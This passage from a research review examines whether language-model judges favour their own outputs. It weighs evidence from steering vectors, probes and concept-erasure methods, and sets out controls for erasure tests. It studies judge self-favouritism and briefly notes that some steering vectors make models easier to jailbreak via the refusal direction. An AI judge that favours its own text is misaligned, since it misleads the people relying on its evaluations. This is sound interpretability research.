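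Correcting the biased verdicts may also be less useful than it seems, because in most of these cases the annotators disagreed with the gold judges and apparently preferred the summary Llama had chosen.

Fine-tuning was the most selective method, but it had better training data. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply. Their pairs came from all three groups of verdicts, so they included cases in which Llama's own summary deserved to win. The optimized vector was trained without such cases. The researchers mention no held-out test set, so both methods may have done well partly because they were tested on their training examples.

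### Which way the vectors pushed

The results suggest that the contrastive vector pushed Llama away from its own summaries regardless of merit. With labels, the steered judge would have chosen GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of the illegitimate cases, 93% of the legitimate ones and 80% of the cases of unbiased agreement. This conclusion holds only if the researchers added the vector with the same sign in all three groups.

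Barzdukas and colleagues probably steered every group in the table with the same sign. The paper gives a single multiplier, 0.1, for the whole table, and in an abstract they describe instability when "applying the same vectors to legitimate evaluations". The appendix plots results for multipliers from −0.5 to 0.5 but doesn't state the sign used for each group in the table.

The order of the summaries could also explain this pattern. Llama's summary comes first in all three examples printed in the paper. If the steered judge saw only that order, a vector that promoted the reply "2" would also reverse most verdicts for Llama's summary and few for GPT-3.5's. If both orders were equally common, a judge that always replied "2" would reverse only half of the verdicts in each group. The researchers ran the original comparisons in both orders and dropped pairs whose verdict changed with the order,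 but they still name order bias as a major confound for the contrastive method.

The optimized vectors' effects don't fit a simple bias against Llama's own text. Without labels, the vector reversed about half of the correct verdicts in both groups, as random replies would. Half of the unbiased agreements changed to favor Llama's own summary, the opposite of what the vector's training rewarded.

Barzdukas and colleagues also report that steering with the optimized vector brought Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary closer to the gold judges' 0.48. The probability fell from 0.72 to 0.54 with labels and from 0.52 to 0.50 without them. This is weak evidence of fairness, because a judge that ignored the summaries and chose at random would average 0.50.

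The researchers take the damage to correct verdicts as a sign that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation, but the way they built the vectors could also explain the damage. A vector optimized without any requirement to preserve legitimate verdicts would probably reverse many of them, however the model represents self-preference.

The biased verdicts may also have been a poor sample of favoritism. Five of the six researchers later co-wrote *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, which warns that current interventions may target noise instead of true self-preference. On general instructions from AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own losing answer 39.1% of the time, but only 6.8 points remained after they subtracted the rate at which it voted for other models' losing answers. On translations, the rate was 42.4%, and 3.1 points remained after the same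 subtraction. Judges were also about as uncertain when voting on their own losing answers as on other models' (r = 0.85). If the XSUM verdicts were similar, most of the "biased" group would be ordinary mistakes on hard pairs, and the contrastive vector would partly encode the difference between hard and easy comparisons.

### Cues with a clean twin

*Inside the Unfair Judge*, released in July 2026, avoids some of these problems by comparing each biased input with an almost identical clean one. Its judges rate one answer at a time from 1 to 10. The researchers took answers to 4,500 benchmark questions and added cues meant to leave the substance unchanged. Each of the seven types of cue had one version meant to raise the score and another meant to lower it.

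Llama-3.1-8B gave clean answers an average score of 5.84. The table shows how the lowering versions changed that average, which cues the researchers imitated by adding a vector, and which they counteracted by subtracting one.

| Cue that lowers the score | Change in score | Imitated | Counteracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note that most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 | Yes | Yes |
| Note that a known extremist provided it | −0.94 | Yes | No |
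| "Citation needed" tags | −0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter wording | −0.60 | Yes | No |
| Note calling it raw, unreviewed AI output | −0.57 | Yes | Yes |
| Prefix "GPT-2:" | −0.38 | No | No |
| Emotional tone | −0.07 | No | No |

The researchers didn't steer the prestige label, the cue closest to authorship. The prefix "GPT-4:", the version of the label meant to raise scores, changed the average score by only 0.01. Steering the label would only have contrasted a strong model with a weak one, not a machine with a person or the judge with another writer.

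The researchers steered the effect of the note about raw AI output in both directions. That note mentions both machine authorship and the lack of human review, so a vector built from it could represent missing review or low quality as easily as machine authorship.

A note about bad reviews could be evidence about quality, so a judge that lowers its score in response is not necessarily biased. The researchers therefore asked people to compare answers with and without four of the cues. The annotators rated the two versions as practically equal in quality, so the judge reacted to these cues more strongly than people did.

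### Finding the bias directions

To find a cue's direction, the researchers kept only the answers whose score the cue had changed as expected, by at least two points. They took the judge's activations at the last token before the score and subtracted those for the clean answer from those for the altered answer. At layer 25, the strongest direction accounted for 39% to 47% of the variation among these differences, and the top five together accounted for 83% to 89%. The researchers conclude that each type of bias occupies three to five directions rather than one.

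They estimated a single main direction in six ways. Three methods summarized the changes in activations, for example by averaging them. The other three drew a boundary between clean answers and the most displaced biased ones. Methods of the same kind gave nearly identical directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.91), but directions from different kinds were only moderately similar (0.55 to 0.65). So there is no unique "bias vector" even for one cue, and erasing one estimate could leave much of another in place.

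Because the researchers selected answers by their change in score, the directions can also encode the score itself. This problem is likely to be worst in the last layers, where the model is about to output a number.

### Random and swapped vectors

The researchers then added each vector to the activations for clean answers, one layer at a time. They looked for the strength that shifted the scores most while keeping at least 93% of the replies valid. The steered scores also had to preserve the ranking of the answers at least as well as the written cue did.

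They measured the shift by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change in score that turns one set of scores into the other. If every score falls by one point, the distance is 1. As controls, they used random vectors of the same length and, for four cues, vectors fitted to the other cues:

| Cue | Written cue | Its own vector | Other cues' vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
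| Bad reviews | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Extremist author | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citation needed | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Raw AI output | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Shorter wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |
| "Carefully revised" (raises scores) | 0.38 | 0.85 | not tested | 0.14 |

Random vectors had 6 to 11 times less effect than a cue's own vector, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. Vectors swapped between cues had more effect than random ones but less than half as much as the cue's own vector. Swapping weakened the effect for every cue, which could not happen if all the vectors worked only by promoting low scores. The researchers conclude that the biases share some directions and that each also has its own component.

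The evidence for a separate component is somewhat weaker for the citation cue, because its 1.62 comes from a boundary vector at layer 30, while the swapped vectors summarized changes in activations and acted at layer 31. The best citation vector that summarized such changes reached 1.21, still well above the 0.71 for swapped vectors.

Steering with a cue's own vector shifted scores about twice as much as the written cue did. For five of the six cues, the strongest effect came from steering at layer 31, the last layer. Almost no processing remains at that point, so the vector acts nearly directly on the probabilities of the possible scores. This shows that the vector can change the output, but not that the judge's earlier layers use the cue in the same way.

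Subtracting the vectors also worked, but less completely. It closed 52% to 62% of the distance between the biased and clean scores for the three cues tested, and 45% to 54% on answers the researchers had not used to fit the vectors. Having another model rewrite the answers neutrally closed only 9% to 15%. Rewriting is a weak comparison for cues such as the bad reviews, since deleting the added note would restore the original answer exactly.

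The researchers subtracted the vectors only from answers whose scores the cue had lowered by at least two points. Someone using the judge in practice would not know which answers these were. Subtracting the same vector from every answer would probably inflate the scores of clean ones, much as the contrastive vector reversed legitimate verdicts in the XSUM experiment. The researchers present steering as a test of causation, not as a debiasing method.

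### Reading a cue and predicting its effect

The researchers also trained classifiers on the judge's activations. These distinguished answers with a score-lowering cue from clean answers with an AUC of 0.97, but predicted whether the judge would lower its score by at least one point with an AUC of 0.84 on the same test set. On three benchmarks left out of the training, a simple linear classifier reached 0.82. GPT-4o mini, which made the prediction from the text alone, reached 0.62.

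Identifying altered answers is the easier task because each one contains a cue, and a classifier only has to detect some trace of it. To predict a lower score, the classifier must also estimate how the judge will respond. The cue "GPT-2:" is easy to detect, but many answers kept the same score with it. Scores are whole numbers, so a cue can make a judge slightly less favorable without changing the score it gives. The researchers explain the gap similarly, arguing that a cue lowers the score only if it moves the activations far enough along the bias direction.

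The same gap could exist for authorship, with a probe identifying machine-written answers almost perfectly in a judge that rarely favors them.

### Sufficient control and natural cause

Successful steering shows that changing the activations along a direction is sufficient to change the verdict, but not that the verdict normally depends on that direction. *Inside the Unfair Judge* makes the same distinction and claims only sufficiency. A steering vector may also work through a property other than the one it is named for. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) gives the example of vectors for various properties, which make a model easier or harder to jailbreak because they overlap with its refusal direction.

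A simple example shows how a direction can control a verdict without being the main cause of a bias. Suppose a judge's preference for its own answer over a rival's is

preference = (difference in style) + 2 × (difference in authorship signal)

and a positive value means that its own answer wins. The judge's own answer leads by 1 in style but by only 0.05 in authorship signal, so the preference is 1.1. If researchers lower the authorship signal of the judge's own answer by 1, the preference becomes −0.9 and the verdict flips. If they erase the signal from both answers, the preference is still 1 and the verdict stands. Authorship has a large effect per unit, but the two answers naturally differ very little in it.

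Steering that fails to change a judge's preference is also ambiguous. In the same judge, adding an equal amount of authorship signal to both answers would leave the preference at 1.1, even if the whole preference came from authorship.

Steering the two options in opposite directions avoids that problem. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers had a model choose between two tasks, adding a preference vector to the tokens of one and subtracting it from the tokens of the other. This controlled the model's choices, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Steering worked best at layer 23, although the probe used to read preferences generalized best at layer 32.

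Researchers could test a judge the same way by adding an "I wrote this" vector to one of two equally good answers and subtracting it from the other. Ackerman and Panickssery's coloring experiment did something similar for claims of authorship. If the judge then preferred the answer marked as its own, researchers would know that the authorship direction can produce favoritism. The direction might still contribute little to the judge's ordinary verdicts, as in the numerical example.

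To measure that contribution, the edit has to match the difference that occurs naturally. If the same answer exists with and without the cue, researchers could replace the first version's value along the direction with the second's. The share of the lost score that this restores would estimate how much of the cue's effect passes through that direction at that layer. Researchers would have to derive the direction from the cue itself, not from answers selected for their lower scores. Otherwise, an edit near the last layer could restore the score directly, whatever had lowered it.

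## Why a judge can stay biased after the concept is erased

If a judge still favors machine-written text after researchers erase an authorship concept, the favoritism may never have depended on that concept. But the erasure may have missed part of the concept or removed something else, or later layers may have undone it. All of these problems have occurred in other models, mostly in experiments that erased gender or grammar.

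### The concept survives in correlated features

Removing a direction takes away one sign of a concept but can leave others. Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed this with word vectors in *Lipstick on a Pig*. An earlier method had computed a gender direction from ten word pairs, such as "he" and "she", and removed it from all words that have no gender by definition. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction hardly changes the distances among such words.

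Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words most biased toward each gender in the original vectors and used a clustering algorithm to split them into two groups without gender labels. The groups matched gender for 99.9% of the words before the removal and 92.5% after. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words to predict the gender of 4,000 others. The removal lowered its accuracy only from 98.3% to 88.9%.

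A judge's own writing may have recognizable features, such as wordy introductions or bold headings. After researchers remove an "I wrote this" direction from its activations, the judge could still reward these features directly, or its later layers could use them to work out who wrote the text. A bias measure based on the erased direction would miss this because the edit gives every text the same value along that direction.

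The word-vector method used a hand-picked direction, while LEACE equalizes the average activations of the two groups. LEACE can still leave a concept detectable. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) tested it in *MANCE* on activations from 13 language models, erasing gender, sycophancy and safety from each. On average, a newly trained neural network could still predict the erased concept 18.6 percentage points more accurately than a constant guess. Linear erasure was enough for sycophancy, so the problem depends on the concept. Authorship may be one of the harder cases, because human and machine texts also differ in how widely their activations spread.

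### The concept was readable but unused

A model may also contain information that it doesn't use for the task at hand. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing grammatical properties from BERT's last layer with INLP, which removes the directions found by a series of probes. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was high to begin with:

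| Property | Probe accuracy (constant guess) | Word accuracy, no edit | Random directions removed | Property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could find the phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing them did no harm. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of erasure (0.085), though six is a small sample for a correlation.

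"Unused" here means that the last layer doesn't use the information when the word is visible. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, erasing information about where phrases end at the last layer lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Phrase boundaries also mattered more at the middle layers than elsewhere.

INLP tends to remove too much, so a change in the model's predictions after erasure is harder to interpret. Finding no change is stronger evidence, because a gentler erasure would probably leave the predictions intact too.

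If erasing authorship at a judge's last layer left its verdicts unchanged, that would be good evidence that the last layer doesn't use authorship. But an earlier layer might already have used it, so researchers would have to repeat the erasure at earlier layers before concluding that the verdicts don't depend on authorship.

### Later layers recover the concept

Linear erasure can leave information that only a nonlinear calculation can extract, and a model's layers are nonlinear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* gives an example with four clusters of points, which can be adapted to authorship. Suppose half of machine texts are formal and tidy and the other half are casual and untidy, while half of human texts are formal and untidy and the other half are casual and tidy. Write +1 for formal and for tidy, and −1 for their opposites. Both groups then average zero on both features,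 so linear erasure removes nothing. But the product of the two features is +1 for every machine text and −1 for every human text, and a later layer could compute it.

A judge that gave each of the four combinations a different mark would reveal the author. The researchers tested this kind of leak on BERT's representations of biographies, after linearly erasing gender from them. They trained a classifier to give the biographies whatever labels would reveal the most about gender. Four to eight labels were enough to recover gender completely. An ordinary judge would probably leak less, because nobody has trained it to reveal authorship.

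Elazar and colleagues found that BERT could recover erased information in later layers. They erased part of speech at one layer and trained new probes at the layers after it. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points below normal when the erasure was at one of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points below when it was in the second half of the network. Later layers may also have copied information from the special tokens at the start and end of the text, which the researchers had not edited. BERT recovered little when the word was hidden and part of speech was erased at the second layer. Later probes then reached only 33% to 42%, little better than a constant guess.

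LEACE doesn't prevent recovery either. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used it to erase a numerical quantity after a model's first block of layers. A probe's R² (the share of the variation it can predict) fell from 0.903 to zero. After the next block's attention step, which combines information from different tokens, a new probe reached 0.909, compared with 0.912 in the unedited model. The researchers note that the model may have recomputed the old representation or formed a different one, and that they measured only whether a probe could read the quantity.

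*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports results for Ouro, a looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times. Removing a concept's direction in every loop left 71% of previously correct answers correct. Removing it only in the second loop left all 42 answers correct, because later loops derived the concept again. Testing only the second loop would have led to the wrong conclusion that the answers didn't depend on the concept.

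Erasing authorship from a judge at a single layer could mislead researchers in the same way. Concept scrubbing, which fits a new erasure at every layer, makes the concept harder to recover. Training probes at the layers after an edit is also useful, because a probe at the edited layer can't detect later recovery.

### The probe learned a correlate

Methods such as INLP assume that a probe trained to detect a concept will rely on that concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this assumption can fail even under conditions that seem ideal. The proof concerns probes that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Even if the concept's own features separate the two groups perfectly, such a probe will also use a correlated feature if it helps separate the examples closest to the boundary.

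For a judge, the most worrying correlate is quality. Suppose a judge's score depends only on quality q and ignores machine style s. Researchers train an authorship probe on texts in which the machine-written ones are also better, and the probe's direction is 0.8 style and 0.6 quality. After they remove this direction, the judge's score becomes

q − 0.6 × (0.8s + 0.6q) = 0.64q − 0.48s

The judge had no bias before the erasure, but now it penalizes machine style. If it had instead rewarded only style, its score would have changed from s to 0.36s − 0.48q, so it would keep about a third of the style bonus and start to penalize quality.

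The researchers found the same kind of damage in real classifiers. They trained classifiers that did not use a given concept, then applied INLP to remove that concept while keeping the classifiers' weights fixed. A good method should have left the predictions unchanged. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%.

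Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, the researchers stopped it when the classifier's accuracy began to fall. By then, changing the concept in the input shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had originally ignored the concept.

Mean projection and LEACE don't train a probe, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly, but they too remove information about quality if the machine texts are better. In the contradiction task, INLP did not reduce the classifier to guessing when concept and task were uncorrelated in the data. For a judge, the equivalent data would be pairs of texts matched for quality.

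### Later layers compensate

A verdict can also change less than expected because later layers of the model compensate for the edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt. This lowered the score of the model's preferred answer, but later layers restored much of the loss, about 70% when the replaced layer was in the middle of the model. Some later attention layers contributed more than usual, and some feed-forward layers that normally suppress the leading answer suppressed it less.

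In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended these tests to individual attention heads, ordinary text and several model families. They define self-repair as the expected drop in the correct word's score minus the actual drop. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads, but the amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the expected drop.

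Some of this repair is a side effect of how the model rescales its activations. Before producing its output, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the division shrinks the remaining components less. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this can account for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend against replacing activations with zeros because that changes the stream's size the most.

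They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They varied the strength of a signal in four models that were giving verdicts on factual statements, and measured how later parts of each model responded. The response of most parts followed a straight line:

response = own contribution + γ × signal strength

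This held for 68 of the 81 later directions they identified. On their account, these parts oppose the signal whenever it is present, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which looks like repair.

The accuracy of an erasure test depends on whether compensation comes from a counterweight or a backup. Suppose an authorship signal adds 1.0 to a judge's preference for its own text and a counterweight subtracts 0.7. Authorship then contributes 0.3 overall, and erasing it correctly lowers the preference by 0.3. A backup would instead do nothing while the signal was present and add 0.7 once it was gone. Authorship would then have contributed 1.0, but erasing it would still lower the preference by only 0.3. If Ahmad and colleagues are right, counterweights are more common, and self-repair is a smaller problem for erasure tests than it first appeared.

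Most of this research removed whole components, whereas concept erasure removes a direction from everything a layer passes on. McGrath and colleagues left open whether single features also have backups. Models also don't always recover. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Some recovered after researchers removed a layer, but TabPFN(2.5) typically did not when the removed layer was early in the network.

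### Nonlinear erasers

Two recent methods are designed to remove what linear erasure leaves behind. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) introduces one of them, Obliviator, which is designed to make activations statistically independent of a concept. Obliviator trains a series of small networks to transform the activations. Each network reduces a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships, while preserving other information in the original activations. If labels for the main task are available, they can guide what Obliviator preserves.

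Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator by training several nonlinear classifiers on BERT's transformed activations. The best classifier did no better than a constant guess. With the strongest competing method, the classifiers still beat a constant guess by 8 to 14 points, depending on the experiment. But Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from its input. When it does, researchers can't put the edited activations back into a running judge.

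MANCE keeps the original dimensions and edits each activation vector in small steps:

1. Train a small neural network to detect the concept.
2. For each text, find the direction in which a change would affect the network's prediction most.
3. Keep only the part of this direction along which the activations of similar texts naturally vary.
4. Reduce the text's component along what is left, then repeat, retraining the network every eight rounds.

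The third step is meant to keep the edited vectors similar to ones the model could produce by itself. A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and an edit called CovMatch, which reduces the difference in spread between the two groups.

Avitan and colleagues compared the methods on 39 combinations of model and concept. For each combination they also chose a second concept to preserve, such as profession when erasing gender. Leakage is how much better than a constant guess a new neural network predicts the erased concept. Damage is the loss of accuracy in predicting the second concept. Each average covers only the combinations where the method stayed within the damage limit:

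| Method | Leakage, damage up to 1 point | Leakage, damage up to 5 points | Fully erased, damage up to 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 points | 18.6 points | 5 of 39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 points | 8.9 points | 16 of 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 points | 4.0 points | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 points | 0.0 points | 34 of 38 |

Adding CovMatch to LEACE cut leakage by about half, so much of the information LEACE left behind was in how the groups were spread out. The same edit could be useful for erasing authorship.

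These results come from probes, and Avitan and colleagues did not measure whether any model behaved differently. They also checked for damage only to the concepts they chose to preserve.

### When style and quality overlap

Stronger erasure does more damage when the concept overlaps with something worth keeping. In the biographies, gender and profession are correlated. MANCE++ fully erased gender in only 3 of 13 models when damage was limited to 1 point, and in 12 when the limit was 5 points. Avitan and colleagues also erased attributes from representations of photographs of faces. Under the stricter of two damage limits, MANCE++ had a usable edit for 39 of 40 attributes when they measured damage to the least correlated attributes, but for only 19 when they measured damage to the most correlated ones, such as lipstick for "male".

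The overlap may depend partly on the model. When Akbari and colleagues gave Obliviator the profession labels, it fully erased gender from the activations of DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat with only a mild loss of accuracy in predicting profession. The loss was larger with BERT. They conclude that the loss reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and profession. A capable judge might likewise represent machine style and quality separately enough for an eraser to remove the style and keep most of the information about quality.

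But no eraser can make the activations independent of the source and still preserve a real difference in quality between the two sources. If the activations at the last layer contain no information about authorship, neither do the scores computed from them, so machine and human texts must receive each score equally often. When a reward model has a linear readout, LEACE already removes any deserved difference in average score, and a perfect nonlinear eraser would remove every other deserved difference too.

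Erasing a concept destroys more of the other information in a representation when the data is unbalanced. In another experiment, Akbari and colleagues erased the author's race, inferred from dialect, from representations of tweets. As they strengthened the correlation between race and happy or sad sentiment in the data, the erasure destroyed more information about sentiment. Fitting an eraser to excellent machine texts and mediocre human ones would probably destroy information about quality in the same way, so nonlinear erasers need quality-matched pairs too.

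### When damage looks like success

An erasure can also change verdicts by damaging the judge's general ability. If an edit damaged Llama-3.3-70B so badly that it guessed on the exam questions from the proxy test, it would vote for its own losing answers about as often as for other models' losing answers. Its measured self-preference would fall from 23.3 points to about zero, whether or not authorship had caused the preference.

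*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers damaged models to impair their language and found a direction associated with each impairment. Removing the direction made the impairment disappear, but removing it from the intact models also changed their answers in all 54 cases. The researchers concluded that the removal was itself destructive, so it did not show that the original damage worked through that direction.

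The choice of erasure method affects this risk. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated part of the BERT experiment with three erasers. The unedited model predicted 94.1% of words correctly. The table shows its accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets:

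| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Detailed part of speech | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Broad part of speech | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

LEACE removed about as much of the information a linear probe could find about grammatical relations as INLP did, but it lowered BERT's accuracy by only seven points. Most of INLP's larger effect therefore came from damage to other information, which made BERT appear to depend almost entirely on grammatical relations.

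### Controls for an erasure test

The usual control for damage is to remove random directions. If that changes the verdicts as much as erasing authorship does, the change can't be attributed to authorship. The comparison is fair only if both edits remove the same number of dimensions, which can differ even when the number of projections is the same. For grammatical relations, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues matched INLP's 779 projections with 779 random ones. The standard small version of BERT has only 768 dimensions, so that many random projections would leave almost nothing. INLP's projections can overlap and so remove fewer dimensions, which may be why random removal did more harm than INLP in two of the three cases.

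Passing this control doesn't rule out damage either. In a further test of nine impairments, *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* found that a target answer's average probability was 0.001 after removing the direction associated with the impairment, compared with 0.244 after removing random directions. This gap doesn't show that the directions represent the impairments, because a direction can be important to a model's language in general without representing the concept researchers named it after.

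Researchers should therefore also check the judge's accuracy on decisions where authorship can't matter. They could use pairs of texts from the same source, or math answers they can verify. If the judge gets worse at these, a drop in favoritism may be due to damage from the erasure.

To check whether the erasure removed the concept, researchers should train new probes, because an edit can make the old probe fail while leaving the information readable in another form. They should train both linear and nonlinear probes, at the edited layer and at later ones, and test them on new texts matched for quality.

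Asking the judge directly who wrote a text shows whether the edit affects the model's ability to use authorship information. The relevant measure is how much more often the judge claims its own texts than other texts, not how often it claims texts overall. If that difference disappears but the favoritism remains, the favoritism doesn't depend on explicit recognition, though it could still depend on implicit recognition.

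Elazar and colleagues also used a control that restores the erased information by attaching the correct labels to the edited activations and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the original drop in accuracy. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used this control for grammatical relations, accuracy reached 96.8% after mean projection and 96.6% after LEACE, but only 87.1% after INLP. The control is less suitable for a judge, because a retrained output layer could learn a new preference based on the author labels.

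It also helps to run the erasure on a judge that shows no favoritism. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* recommends such a check, since a sound method should leave an unbiased classifier unbiased. The paper also proposes a score for the remaining bias, based on cases where the usual correlation fails. For a judge that favors machine text, these are the pairs in which the human text is better:

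score = |1 − (judge's accuracy on these pairs) / (an unbiased judge's accuracy on them)|

If the judge gets 60% of these pairs right and an unbiased judge gets 80% right, the score is 0.25. A judge that got every pair right because the erasure had made it biased against machine text could also score 0.25, so researchers should report the two accuracies as well.

Together, the controls separate most of the possible explanations:

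| New probes | Authorship question | Favoritism | Unrelated judgments | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed at the edited layer | Gap remains | Remains | Unchanged | The erasure missed part of the concept |
| Fail at the edited layer, succeed later | Gap remains | Remains | Unchanged | Later layers recovered the concept |
| Fail at every layer | Gap disappears | Remains | Unchanged | The favoritism doesn't depend on the concept |
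| Fail at every layer | Gap disappears | Disappears | Worse | The erasure may have damaged the judge |
| Fail at every layer | Gap disappears | Disappears | Unchanged | The favoritism depended on the concept or a close correlate |

Results will often fall between these rows, with favoritism partly reduced and probes slightly better than chance. The last row also doesn't show whether the judge used authorship or a style feature correlated with it. For unlabelled texts, researchers can't settle this by changing the author while keeping the style constant, because the judge can infer authorship only from style and content. They can still compare the effect of erasing authorship with the effect of erasing single style features.
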